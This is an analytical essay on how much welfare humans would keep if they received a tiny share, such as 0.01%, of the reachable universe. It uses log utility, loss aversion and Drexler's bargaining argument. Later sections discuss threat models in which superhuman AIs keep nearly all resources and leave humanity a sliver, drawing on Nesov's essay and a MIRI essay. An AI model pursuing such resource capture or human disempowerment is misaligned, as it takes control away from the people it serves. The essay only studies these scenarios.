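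More recent work narrows the range somewhat. In 2022 the economists Ali Elminejad, Tomas Havranek and Zuzana Irsova combined the estimates in 92 studies of consumption and saving. They found that journals tend to publish larger estimates. After correcting for this, they put the average curvature at about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. An average of about 1 is encouraging for log utility, but we can't tell from it whether the curvature is 0.9 or 1.1, or whether it stays the same for people far richer than anyone today.

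If a curvature of 2 did hold all the way up, even a minute share of the universe would be practically as good as the whole. Such a curve also has strange consequences at ordinary levels. Wakker shows that someone with a curvature of 2 and no other resources would prefer a sure $2 to a coin flip between $1 and any larger sum, even a trillion dollars.

### A ceiling on welfare

Some people have reasons other than measured curvature for thinking welfare has an upper limit. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that any utility function without an upper limit leads to a version of Bernoulli's coin-tossing puzzle. Adding a constant inside the logarithm doesn't prevent this, because log(1 + x/k) still rises without limit. If the prizes grow fast enough that the welfare from them doubles with every toss, the game has infinite expected welfare on that curve too.

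The philosopher William MacAskill suggests that people who believe in an upper limit to value probably do so because of common-sense intuitions, which imply a limit that is very low by cosmic standards. He thinks that if humanity built a society within the solar system that ordinary people would recognise as wonderful, it would already be more than halfway from zero to the limit. He was discussing the value of a whole future, not one person's welfare, but the same reasoning could apply to a fixed number of people.

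A simple curve of this kind is x/(x + h), which starts at zero, approaches 1 and reaches one half when resources equal h. Suppose h is an equal share of the Sun's output, 5 × 10¹⁶ watts per person. If the endowment is the reachable universe, the small share is 10¹⁶ times h, and humans lose only about one part in 10¹⁶ of their welfare by accepting it. If the endowment is only the solar system, the whole endowment is worth one half and the small share is worth 0.0001, so humans keep 0.02% of that welfare.

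That last result seems far too low. The small share of the Sun's output would give each person 500 million times as much power as people use in an affluent country. If that is enough for a wonderful life, the halfway level should be much lower. With h at a million watts, the small share of the solar system is worth 99.99998% as much as the whole. A ceiling on welfare can therefore make a tiny share almost as good as everything, provided that the welfare from the tiny share is already close to the ceiling.

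MacAskill also gives a reason to doubt that welfare must level off. If technology could extend lives indefinitely, and a person's welfare were proportional to the number of happy years they lived, more resources could keep adding welfare at a steady rate. Someone with 0.01% of the energy might then live 0.01% as long and have 0.01% of the welfare.

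## Working out what humans keep and what they give up

Under pure log utility, a 0.01% share gives each person 4 log units less welfare than the whole endowment would. The share can therefore be 90% as good as the whole only if the whole endowment is at least 40 log units above the zero point.

### The 0.01% share of five endowments

The reachable universe is the most favourable case. Its 4 × 10⁴⁶ W, divided among 8.2 billion people, comes to 4.9 × 10³⁶ W each, and 0.01% of that is 4.9 × 10³² W. If welfare is zero at 100 W, the power of a human body, then

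welfare of the whole = log(4.9 × 10³⁶ / 100) = 34.7

welfare of the share = log(4.9 × 10³² / 100) = 30.7

and the share is 88.5% as good as the whole. Moving the zero up to 10,000 W, the energy use per person in an affluent country, subtracts 2 from both numbers and lowers the ratio to 87.8%. Each percentage is also the kept fraction for someone who starts from that level.

| Endowment | Each person's 0.01% | Kept, zero at bodily subsistence | Kept, zero at present affluence |
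|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable universe | 4.9 × 10³² W | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| Milky Way | 4.9 × 10²³ W | 84% | 83% |
| The Sun's whole output | 4.9 × 10¹² W | 73% | 68% |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2,400 W | 26% | −18% |
| 1,000 times present affluence | 1,000 W | 20% | −33% |

Moving the zero changes the result by less than 1 percentage point for the universe, 4 for the Sun's output and 53 for an endowment of a thousand times present affluence. In that last case, the share is ten times what a body needs but only a tenth of what affluent people use now. The same standard of living therefore counts as 20% when zero is set at bodily need and −33% when it is set at present affluence.

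Shulman and Bostrom wrote only that (C) "may" be 90% or more as desirable as (A), and for the reachable universe log utility puts it within about two percentage points of 90%. With the zero at bodily subsistence, humans would reach 90% by keeping 0.034% of the reachable universe instead of 0.01%. To reach the same level with smaller endowments, they would need 3.4% of the Sun's output, or almost a third of an endowment a thousand times present affluence. Even for the output of the Milky Way, 0.01% is only 83% or 84% as good as the whole.

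Other ways of counting the universe don't change the kept fraction much. The estimates of what people could reach ran from 27.5 to 33.0 log units above affluence, which gives kept fractions of 85% to 88%. Measuring in money, with one large jump in efficiency, gave 36.3 log units and a kept fraction of 89%. Only the lifetime stock of starlight, at 41.2 log units, passes the test, with a kept fraction of 90.3%, but the logarithm of a lifetime total is a poor measure of welfare.

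### Giving a subsistence life some value

Setting zero at bodily subsistence implies that life at that level is worth nothing to the person living it. Shulman's formula instead sets death at zero and gives such a life a welfare of s, so the distance from zero to the reachable universe is 34.7 + s. For each value of s, the second column of the next table shows the highest chance of death that someone would accept to go from $120 a year to nearly $38,000.

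| s | Highest acceptable chance of death | Kept, reachable universe | Kept, Sun's output | Kept, 1,000 times affluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 88.6% | 74% | 27% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 89.2% | 77% | 47% |
| 5.3 | 32% | 90.0% | 80% | 61% |
| 10 | 20% | 91.0% | 84% | 73% |

The 0.01% share of the universe is 90% as good as the whole only if s is about 5 or more. That may seem a modest requirement, since many people would refuse a one-in-three chance of death even to escape dire poverty. For the same share of the Sun's output, s would have to be 25, and someone with that value would refuse any chance of death above 9% to escape the same poverty.

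The price people put on small risks points to a much lower s. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) starts from a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left. That makes each year worth $250,000, or roughly six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000.

By Landsburg's formula, a year worth six years' consumption has a welfare of 6 natural units, or 2.6 log units. Neutral consumption is then $40,000 divided by e⁶, or about $99 a year.

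If average American consumption corresponds to 10,000 W, then a life at 100 W has an s of only 0.6. The reachable universe is 32.7 + 2.6 = 35.3 log units above neutral, and humans keep 88.7%. To reach 90%, an affluent life would have to be 7.3 log units above neutral, or 16.8 natural units. Each year would then be worth almost 17 years' consumption, and the 40 remaining years would be worth about $27 million. Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* reports that the US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million in 2024, about half as much.

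The wage evidence deserves more weight here than the imagined gambles, which can overstate s if people dislike risk. With log utility, it supports "almost nine tenths" for the reachable universe, and "90+%" only if the value of life is unusually high.

### Shares of a billionth and less

Because welfare is logarithmic, humans could receive a share far smaller than the 0.01% in policy (C) and still keep much of the welfare they would get from the whole endowment. A billionth (10⁻⁹) of the reachable universe's power is about the output of the Milky Way, and 10⁻²⁰ is about the output of the Sun. The next table gives the kept fractions for these shares, first with the zero at bodily subsistence and then at present affluence.

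| Share | Log units given up | Kept, reachable universe | Kept, Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4 | 88.5% or 87.8% | 73% or 68% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 74% or 72% | 39% or 29% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 20 | 42% or 39% | nobody survives |

Humans could thus give away every star but one and keep about 40% of the welfare that the universe could bring them. If zero is set at bodily subsistence, they would keep half of that welfare with one part in 2 × 10¹⁷ of the universe's resources. The last entry in the table has no percentage because 10⁻²⁰ of the Sun's output is half a milliwatt per person, far less energy than a body needs. The formula would still give −36% or −58%, depending on where zero is set, but people could not live on that little energy.

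These results apply to a fixed number of people with logarithmic welfare. On a moral view that values resources in proportion to their quantity, a future limited to our galaxy would be almost worthless compared with the best possible one. *Better Futures*, Forethought's essay series on how good the long-term future could be, puts its value at one 20-billionth of the best future's, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

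A share of about a billionth also comes up in discussions of AI. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a superintelligent AI that surrounds the Sun with energy collectors. To leave a gap for Earth's sunlight, the AI would have to give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Humans would lose 9.3 log units by having only that sunlight instead of the whole output. They would keep 36% of the welfare that the whole output would give them if zero is set at bodily subsistence, and 26% if it is set at affluence.

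The essay compares the AI's sacrifice to Bernard Arnault giving away $77.18 of his $170 billion, and points out that he doesn't send people that sum when they ask. A kept fraction measures what a share is worth to those who get it, but not whether anyone will let them have it.

### Nine tenths kept, and more than an affluent life given up

With Jones's figures, the same calculation supports two statements that seem to conflict. The next table lists the welfare levels in log units above neutral and as multiples of the welfare in an average American life today.

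| Situation | Log units above neutral | Multiples of an affluent life |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral consumption | 0 | 0 |
| Affluent life today | 2.6 | 1 |
| (C), 0.01% of the reachable universe | 31.3 | 12.0 |
| (A), all of it | 35.3 | 13.5 |

Humans who accept (C) keep 31.3 of 35.3 log units, or almost nine tenths. The 4 log units they give up are one and a half times all the welfare in an affluent life today. A tenth of a very large total can still be a large amount. Someone who loses 5% of a billion dollars, for example, keeps nearly all of it but loses $50 million, which is more than most people earn in a lifetime.

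"Almost nine tenths" measures how close (C) comes to the best that humans could have, counting from a life of no value. To compare the loss with something outside the bargain, such as the lives that a policy might save, people need the amount of welfare between (C) and (A), which is one and a half affluent lives per person. For 8.2 billion people, that gap contains as much welfare each year as 12.6 billion people would have at today's American living standards.

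If the endowment is only a thousand times present affluence, humans keep 29% of the welfare above neutral but still give up the welfare of one and a half affluent lives. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how much people lose.

The logarithm already allows for diminishing returns, which is why losing 99.99% of a person's part of the universe lowers their welfare by only 4 units. Discounting those units because the person already has 31 others would count the same effect twice. Some philosophers, called prioritarians, think a given amount of welfare matters more when it goes to someone worse off, but that is a separate moral claim, and anyone who relies on it should state it. It would also change the 89%, because the units near the top would count for less in the total as well.

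It is also hard to believe that someone with 4.9 × 10³² W could gain more from further resources than an average American gains from having $40,000 a year instead of $99. That is a good reason to doubt that welfare stays logarithmic at such high levels of resources. If welfare approaches a ceiling instead, the last 99.99% of the resources may add almost nothing to it. But anyone who rejects the logarithm for this reason can no longer use it to calculate that humans keep 89%, and needs to argue for (C) with a different curve.

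### How far the reversal depends on the zero

The 4 units exceed the welfare of an affluent life whenever neutral consumption is more than one ten-thousandth of affluent consumption, which is $4 a year for someone who consumes $40,000. Since 4 base-10 log units equal 9.2 natural log units, the reversal holds for that person as long as 40 years of life are worth less than about $14.7 million.

Trammell sets the zero much higher, at $1,000 a year in 2025 dollars, around the global poverty line. The next table compares that choice with the others, again with $40,000 a year as affluence and the reachable universe as the endowment.

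| How the zero is set | Affluent life, in log units | Loss under (C), in affluent lives | Kept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a year (Trammell) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 88.3% |
| Year of life worth six years' consumption (Jones) | 2.6 | 1.5 | 88.7% |
| $13.7 million for 40 years of life | 3.7 | 1.1 | 89.0% |
| $27 million for 40 years of life | 7.3 | 0.5 | 90.0% |

The kept fraction changes by less than 2 percentage points from top to bottom, while the loss in affluent lives falls to about a fifth. If zero is set low enough to give 90%, an affluent life is worth so much that the reversal disappears. The reversal therefore occurs when humans keep "almost nine tenths", and someone who insists on a full 90% for the reachable universe can avoid it. Most of the evidence favours the higher zeros. Nine of the ten estimates of neutral consumption from gambles, wages and surveys are less than 4 log units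 below an income of $50,000.

For people outside rich countries, the loss is larger relative to their current lives. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2024) studies how much population growth contributes to social welfare, weighting that growth by a value-of-life factor that averages nearly 3 across countries since 1960. If this factor is the same multiple of yearly consumption that Jones puts at six for Americans, then under log utility a factor of 3 places the average life 1.3 log units above neutral. The 4 units given up under (C) are about three times that.

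### Goods that nobody can buy yet

All these figures assume that the link between resources and welfare stays the same as technology advances. Trammell questions this, arguing that even unlimited quantities of the goods sold in London in 1500 would probably leave a typical person worse off than a large enough quantity of the goods sold there in 2025. If so, no single curve relating resources to welfare can describe both periods.

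Trammell tests this with data on the dollar value of a life and on interest rates. The dollar value of a life is its welfare divided by the welfare that an extra dollar adds. Interest rates show how quickly the welfare from an extra dollar is falling, because people save until a dollar spent now is worth as much to them as a dollar plus interest spent later. Together, the two show how fast welfare grows, with death as zero, without assuming a shape for the welfare curve.

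By this method, life in the United States became 6.7 times as good between 1940 and 2024 if people don't discount the future, and 36 times as good if they discount it by 2% a year. With log utility and the zero at $1,000, a year of life became only 1.9 times as good. Trammell warns that official values of life for 2024 may not be comparable with the estimate for 1940. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, find that lifetime welfare may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while standard curves show it roughly doubling. But if the correct interest rate is 4 percentage points above the one they use, their method implies that welfare has fallen by more than half.

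The method is too fragile to correct the kept fractions, since it can turn a fivefold rise into a fall. But the idea behind it shows what could change them. If new goods, such as cures for ageing, became cheap enough for everyone under both (A) and (C), they would add the same welfare in each case, so the loss would stay at 4 log units while the total grew. With Jones's zero, an extra 4.7 log units from such goods would raise the kept fraction to 90%. Goods that people could afford only under (A) would lower it.

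### Signs that a claim has hidden its zero

Some authors state their zero, which lets readers check what depends on it. Trammell, for example, sets zero at $1,000 a year, which makes a year of life 1.9 times as good as it was in 1940. If Americans now consume about $60,000 a year, that ratio implies they consumed about $8,700 in 1940. With the zero at $100, the same growth in consumption would make a year of life only 1.4 times as good.

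Forethought's scale assigns 0 to human extinction without a morally valuable successor and 1 to a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Forethought calls a future "near-best" if its value is above 0.9, meaning it is better than a 90% chance of the 99.99th-percentile future and a 10% chance of extinction. Because Forethought defines both points, readers who prefer a different zero can still interpret the 0.9.

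Several signs suggest that an author has not been so careful:

- The claim gives a percentage or a multiple of welfare, such as "90% as good" or "twice as happy", and no level at which welfare is zero. A stated reference level is enough if the claim is only about gains from that level.
- The only reason for the percentage is that the endowment is enormous. Shulman and Bostrom's claim shows both this sign and the one above.
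- The formula takes the logarithm of a plain sum of money. Entering the sum in cents, or per month instead of per year, will show whether the result depends on the currency or the period.
- One of the options leaves people with nothing, and the author gives it a finite value on a logarithmic scale. There must be a cut-off or an inner constant somewhere, and its size may determine the answer.
- The author gives the share only as a percentage. Converting it into watts or dollars per person shows whether people would be richer or poorer than they are now, or dead.
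- The author concludes from a high percentage that the loss is small. Dividing the loss in log units by the welfare of an ordinary life today may show that it is larger than everything such a life contains.

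## Deciding whether the loss is measured from today or from the whole

Whether policy (C) counts as a loss depends on what people compare it with. Having 0.01% of the reachable universe is an enormous gain over the way anyone lives today, but it means giving up 99.99% of the resources when compared with having everything. People might also compare it with what they would get under a fair division. The table shows all three comparisons for an affluent person, with the reachable universe as the endowment and an even split between humans and digital minds as one example of a fair division.

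| Reference level | What counts as a loss | Policy (C), in log units from that level |
|---|---|---|
| What people have now | Becoming poorer than today | +28.7 |
| The whole endowment | Getting anything less than everything | −4.0 |
| Half of the endowment | Getting less than half | −3.7 |

Each person has the same resources in all three rows, and (A) is 4 log units better than (C) whichever row we use. Under pure log utility, the reference level therefore can't change anyone's choice, but it affects how large the loss looks next to the possible gain. It can also change choices if people give losses more weight than gains.

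### Drexler's two parties

The engineer Eric Drexler gives one argument for measuring from the present in the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) and a 2024 article of the same name. Drexler argues that the prospect of great wealth could make people less inclined to fight over how to divide it.

If two parties each hold half of a fixed stock of resources, one can gain only what the other loses. Drexler then lets the stock grow, first by 50% and then a thousandfold, and asks how much a party would gain by taking 90% instead of half. The next table gives the answers in log units, measured from each party's initial holdings.

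| Total resources | Each party, after an even split | Party with 90% | Party with 10% | Part of the larger party's gain that comes from taking more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0 | 0.26 | −0.70 | 100% |
| 1.5 times as much | 0.18 | 0.43 | −0.52 | 59% |
| 1,000 times as much | 3.00 | 3.26 | 2.30 | 8% |

Taking 90% instead of 50% always multiplies a party's resources by 1.8, which is worth 0.26 units in base-10 logarithms, or 0.59 in natural logarithms. Without growth, this is the party's whole gain from today. After a thousandfold expansion, it is only 8% of the total gain, because an even split would bring 3 base-10 units. The expansion matters even more to the other party. When its share falls from half to a tenth, it ends up much poorer than today if the stock grows by 50%, but 200 times as rich if the stock grows a thousandfold.

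Drexler puts the usual growth of the world economy at about 3.5% a year. At that rate, 50% growth takes 12 years and a thousandfold expansion takes about 200, so nobody making an ordinary political decision plans for the latter. Drexler thinks AI could bring an expansion that large within the period that a single decision covers.

Greed is also risky, because a party that tries to take 90% will meet resistance, and a war could destroy what both sides hoped to gain. Under log utility, a party that can be sure of half should not try for 90% if the attempt has more than an 8% chance of leaving it where it is today. If failure would leave it worse off than today, the acceptable risk is even lower. Drexler concludes that each party does best by aiming for a division that the others find reasonably fair.

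### Drexler's footnote

Pure log utility supports the warning about risk but not the claim that 90% becomes less attractive in itself, because the step from 50% to 90% is worth 0.26 log units both before and after the expansion. Drexler concedes this in a footnote to the article version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The footnote describes someone who receives $100,000 a year and considers two pairs of outcomes. In the first, the person stays at $100,000 or rises to $200,000. In the second, the person rises to $100 million or $200 million. The difference in log utility is the same within each pair, but most people would care far more about the first difference. Drexler infers that the value of an outcome depends on the situation from which someone views it.

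Another explanation is that welfare flattens faster than the logarithm, so the second $100 million adds less than the second $100,000 wherever people start. With a curvature of 2, it adds a thousandth as much. To tell the two explanations apart, we could ask people who already have $100 million a year how hard they would work to double it. If welfare flattens faster than the logarithm, they should be willing to do very little. If value depends on the starting position, they might be as eager as the person on $100,000, and taking 90% would become appealing again once both parties were rich.

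Drexler also says that the argument applies to one decision about the whole expansion, not to a series of small ones. The distinction matters because a thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings, and the parties would have more reason to fight over shares if they had to divide the resources afresh at each one. In a single doubling, each party would gain 0.30 log units from an even split, while a party that took 90% would gain 0.56. Almost half of that larger gain would come from taking more than a fair share, and a party left with 10% would be poorer than before the doubling.

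Policy (C) is also much more lopsided than anything in Drexler's example. After a thousandfold expansion, a 0.01% share would leave humanity with a tenth of what it has now. The 4 log units given up under (C) would be only 8% of the gain from today if the endowment were 10⁵¹ times present resources, but the reachable universe is less than 10³³ times present resources.

### Why losses weigh more than gains

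Reference dependence, the idea that value depends on a starting position, is central to the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Water at 20°C feels warm to a hand that has been in colder water and cool to a hand that has been in warmer water. According to Kahneman, in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003), people judge money similarly, by changes rather than levels. Bernoulli had assumed that a given fortune has the same utility however its owner came by it, which Kahneman calls "Bernoulli's error".

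Two of Kahneman's gambles, with starting sums added here for illustration, show the problem. Someone with $10,000 can take an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, and most people refuse. Someone with $10,100 must choose between losing $100 for certain and an even chance of winning $50 or losing $200, and most people gamble. Yet both are choosing between $10,000 for certain and an even chance of $10,150 or $9,900. If only final wealth matters, both should choose the same way, and under log utility both should gamble. People seem to choose differently because the first problem starts from a level they would like to keep and the second from one they are about to lose.

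Kahneman and Tversky's explanation includes loss aversion: losing a sum is more unpleasant than gaining the same sum is pleasant. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that most of a group of undergraduates would not stake $10 on a coin toss unless they stood to win at least $30. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combines 607 estimates from 150 articles and finds that losses count 1.955 times as much as gains on average. The effect may be weaker, as Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart put the figure at 1.31 in 2018, though from a much smaller set of studies.

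If losses of welfare also count double, someone who measures from the whole endowment will feel the 4 log units lost under (C) as strongly as a gain of 8, while someone who measures from today will feel no loss. But the experiments involved small sums or ordinary objects that people owned or expected to get, not galaxies, which nobody owns. Kahneman notes that the reference level is usually the status quo, and that people mind out-of-pocket losses much more than missed opportunities. So most people would probably see (C) as a gain, unless they had come to believe that the universe was already theirs.

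The wording alone might decide whether people measure the loss from today or from the whole. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as letting 400 die. "Humans receive more than anyone has ever had" and "humans lose 99.99% of everything" describe policy (C) equally well, and a survey could probably get opposite answers depending on which it used.

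### Welfare or bias

These findings describe how people choose, but they don't show whether seeing an outcome as a loss really makes it worse for them.

The case for calling it a bias starts with examples such as the investor in *Optimal Stopping with Behaviorally Biased Agents* (2021), who keeps a stock because its price is below what the investor paid for it. The purchase price has no bearing on how the stock will do from now on. Loss aversion can also lead people to choose something that is worse in every respect. Kahneman and Tversky gave 150 people two choices to make together:

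- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most of them (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When Kahneman and Tversky showed people the combined gambles, everyone picked the better one. Experience also seems to help. According to Kahneman, John List found that practised traders of sports cards were less reluctant than others to part with things they owned.

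But people do feel losses. Kahneman describes one investor whose wealth has fallen from 4 million to 3 million and another whose wealth has risen from 1 million to 1.1 million. The first has more reason to be satisfied with her finances, but the second is probably happier today. Kahneman thinks a theory of choice that ignores the pain of losing will give bad advice, because "the long term is not where life is lived". However, he and Tversky offered their theory to describe choices, not to set a standard for them. Starmer and Sugden (2025), in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, report that he saw the study of intuitive judgement as his main research programme and compared such judgements to perceptions.

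In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2023) say economists haven't settled whether loss aversion is a bias or a genuine preference, and they work out what follows on either view. They study German workers, more of whom retire at exactly the official "normal" age than financial incentives can explain. Raising that age lowers the amount of leisure that workers regard as normal. If loss aversion is a bias, the change helps workers who had been retiring too early for their own good. If it is a genuine preference, the change makes workers feel better about the leisure they have. In a simple model of loss aversion, a lower reference level improves welfare on both views.

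Taken at face value, this would mean setting the normal age as high as possible. Reck and Seibold give several reasons not to, including that workers may also have a reference level for their consumption. The version published in 2026 reports benefits only from "local" increases.

The German workers' experience does not imply that humans would be better off expecting little of the universe, because the workers were not bargaining with anyone. If lower expectations led humans to accept 0.01% when they could have had 10%, each person would give up 3 log units in exchange for less disappointment.

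A reasonable compromise is to count the pain of a loss when people will feel it, and to disregard a loss that exists only in the wording of a choice. Kahneman and Tversky distinguish these as experience value and decision value. By this test, measuring from the whole endowment adds little weight to the loss under (C), because few people are likely to grieve for galaxies they never had. The 4 log units still count, because they measure what people could have enjoyed, whether or not they mind missing it.

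### A good life on a sliver

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong, describes a future in which AIs far more capable than humans keep nearly everything and leave humanity a tiny sliver. Nesov considers this a likely result of the present course of AI development, and thinks humanity would lose a great deal even if nobody was unhappy about it. In the comments, Nesov gives humanity perhaps a 2% chance of getting a significant part of the endowment and a 20% chance of extinction.

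Humans left with a tiny share of the endowment could still live very well. The AIs holding the rest would need almost none of their resources to keep humans alive, and training on human writing might make them care about people at least a little. They would have no use for humans, so they would have no reason to exploit them the way farmers exploit animals for profit. Nesov expects the AIs to run the human part of the world about as well as its resources allow.

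Nesov objects to the limit on those resources. Individual humans could never grow into minds as powerful as the strongest AIs, because a given amount of matter can do only so much computing. In the very distant future, when the stars have gone out and matter may decay, a civilisation with a tiny share would have to shrink or end sooner than one with more. Nesov also thinks that humanity has a claim to the whole. It is the only known civilisation that could settle the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach, and it would create its own rival by building AIs. It could instead delay building them, perhaps for a thousand years, until it knew how to keep control. By Ord's estimate of the losses from delay, waiting a thousand years would put only about one in five million reachable galaxies out of range.

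If a fixed number of people have log utility and the sliver is 0.01%, the limit leaves each of them 4 log units worse off. Nesov would probably reject both the fixed population and the log utility. Nesov uses "the future of humanity" to mean all the minds that will ever descend from our civilisation. More resources could support more of these minds and let each one live longer, so 0.01% of the resources might bring only about 0.01% of the welfare. Much of the disagreement between Nesov and a defender of (C) is therefore about whose welfare counts and what resources can provide, and they would still disagree if they both measured the loss from the whole.

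Readers of Nesov's essay raised other objections. One asked why an intelligent being must always want more, when most wisdom traditions recommend balance and detachment from desire. Another replied that greedy minds would outcompete the rest unless something restrained them. A third pointed out that the head of a trillion-dollar company is usually less ruthless than a warlord, so the greediest do not always win, though this may be because states and laws restrain the greedy. If people could be content with a tiny share, the limit would matter less to them, but they would still depend on the AIs' restraint.

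That restraint may not last. One reader thought Nesov's future depends on a fragile balance, in which AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out and AIs that valued them slightly more would share real power. Nesov agrees that the argument requires AIs that care about humans at least minimally. Drexler is more hopeful about security. He believes good defences could protect a weak party from a much richer one, but says the subject needs more study. The kept fractions in the previous section assume that humans can hold on to their share. If they can't, calling (C) nearly nine tenths as good as (A) leaves out the most important difference between them.

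Measuring from the whole has its own drawback. Two parties can't both have everything, so if each measures from the whole, both lose under any division. Even an equal split counts as a loss of 0.30 log units for each, or 0.60 if losses count double. Drexler's parties could both see the same split as a gain of 3 log units, which makes agreement much easier.

### What a fair share would be

Measuring only from the present has the opposite drawback, because almost any offer then looks generous. It ignores that missing a gain can be a loss to someone who was entitled to it. Suppose a company finds oil under a village and offers to double every villager's income in exchange for all of it. The villagers would be better off than before, but if the oil is theirs, most people would say the company is cheating them, even though they have never had any money from the oil.

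It is hard to say whether humans are like the villagers. Nesov treats the universe as humanity's to claim because nobody else is known to be there. Someone could answer that digital minds would do most of the labor needed to make it useful, and that being born first gives humans a weak claim to 4 billion galaxies.

An equal division avoids judging such titles, but the parties would still have to agree on what to make equal. If humans as a group get half and digital minds get the other half, (C) leaves humans 3.7 log units below their equal share. If every mind gets the same amount and there are 9,999 digital minds for every human, humans' equal share is exactly 0.01%, so they lose nothing under (C). With a million digital minds per human, (C) would give humans a hundred times their equal share.

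Equal shares for all minds would also reward copying. Digital minds could double their claim by doubling their number, and humans couldn't multiply as fast. The parties could prevent this by fixing the shares at some date, but a date before the first digital minds exist would leave digital minds with nothing.

Drexler suggests that a large expansion makes rival ideas of fairness matter less, which is true when the ideas are close together. If one party thinks 40% is its fair share and ends up with 60%, the difference is 0.18 log units, less than 6% of its gain from a thousandfold expansion. But the difference between half of the endowment and 0.01% is 3.7 log units, more than the entire gain from an even split of a thousandfold expansion.

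### When people get used to being rich

People may use a different reference level after the expansion from the one chosen today. Kahneman and Tversky imagine identical twins who find two places equally attractive and then have to live apart, one in each. Once the twins regard their new homes as normal, each gives more weight to the other place's disadvantages than to its advantages, so both prefer to stay.

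The same process could weaken Drexler's argument. Once both parties are used to having half of the larger stock, the only gain left is again the move from 50% to 90%, as it was before the expansion. A promise to share equally, made when both were poor, might then seem less worth keeping. But the party that stood to drop from 50% to 10% would lose 0.70 log units, or 1.40 if losses count double, and would resist strongly, so loss aversion could help preserve a division once it was in place.

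Under (C), people might come to see a small share as normal within a generation. Some psychologists have gone further and suggested that people adapt so quickly to any improvement that its effects never last long, an idea known as the hedonic treadmill. If adaptation were complete, (A) would soon feel no better than (C), but neither would feel better than life today, and escaping poverty would bring no lasting benefit. Surveys that show higher satisfaction among people with higher incomes are evidence against complete adaptation, though they don't cover anyone nearly as rich as people would be under (C).

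People also compare themselves with others. Kahneman and Tversky mention an employee who experiences a raise as a loss because everyone else in the office got a bigger one. *Keeping up with "The Joneses"* (2022) uses neighbours' consumption as the reference level in its model. Some people in the model benefit when consumption becomes more expensive, because their neighbours then consume less. If humans cared only about how their total resources compared with those of digital minds, (C) would leave them 4 log units below parity whether the endowment was a planet or the universe.

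Drexler expects such comparisons to matter less as wealth rises, but not to disappear. In the 2018 talk, he describes a much richer world where billionaires build starships and the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. Most people would accept being poor in that world more readily than being poor today, but Drexler admits that the wish for power over others would remain a problem.

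## Choosing between a sure small share and a gamble for everything

A realistic choice for humanity would be between a settlement that guarantees 0.01% of the universe and a struggle for all of it that might fail. Under log utility, the two options are equally good when the chance of winning equals the kept fraction, provided we measure that fraction from what people would be left with if they lost.

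### The lowest acceptable chance of winning

Let S be one person's sure small share, E that person's part of the whole endowment, and F the fallback, meaning what the person has if the gamble fails. The gamble pays E with probability p and F otherwise. The person is indifferent when

p · log(E) + (1 − p) · log(F) = log(S),

which gives

p = (log(S) − log(F)) / (log(E) − log(F)).

This is the kept fraction, with the fallback as the reference level.

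Suppose the endowment is the reachable universe and the fallback is present affluence. Compared with the sure share, winning the gamble adds 4 log units and losing it subtracts 28.7. The gamble and the sure share are equally good when the chance of winning is 87.8%, because the expected gain (87.8% of 4) and the expected loss (12.2% of 28.7) are then both about 3.5. The next table shows the same calculation for other fallbacks.

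| What each person has after losing | Calculation in log units | Lowest acceptable chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share of the Milky Way's output | 5.0 / 9.0 | 56% |
| An equal share of the Sun's output | 16.0 / 20.0 | 80% |
| Present affluence | 28.7 / 32.7 | 88% |
| Death, with s = 2.5 | 33.2 / 37.2 | 89% |
| No resources, on the pure logarithm | no value | would refuse at any odds |

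Someone who cared only about the average amount of resources would take the gamble at any chance of winning above 0.01%. Under log utility, the chance must be thousands of times higher, because the sure share already provides most of the welfare that the whole endowment would. Like the kept fraction, the required chance changes greatly with small changes in the curvature of the utility function.

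The last row of the table follows from the logarithm falling to minus infinity at zero. No finite fallback has nearly as strong an effect. The required chance would rise to 99% only if losing left people 400 log units below the whole endowment, and people would starve at a level far above that.

### When losing means death

An outer constant normally doesn't affect choices. But if losing means death, the constant represents how much better an ordinary life is than being dead, and it can change what people should choose.

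It has little effect on the choice between the small share and the whole, but it matters more to people who are gambling with the lives they have now.

With the constant that Jones uses, an average American life is 2.6 log units above death and an equal share of the reachable universe is 35.3 above it. Someone with such a life should therefore gamble it for that share if the chance of winning exceeds 2.6/35.3, or 7.4%, which means accepting a risk of death of up to 92.6%. If the prize were only the 0.01% share, the highest acceptable risk would still be 91.7%. Valuing 40 years of life at $13.7 million instead of about $10 million lowers the 92.6% figure to 90%.

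Few people with comfortable lives would accept a nine-in-ten chance of death for any fortune. Anyone who finds this gamble absurd has reason to doubt that welfare stays logarithmic over 33 factors of ten. But a similar question arises with much smaller gains, where log utility is harder to dismiss.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

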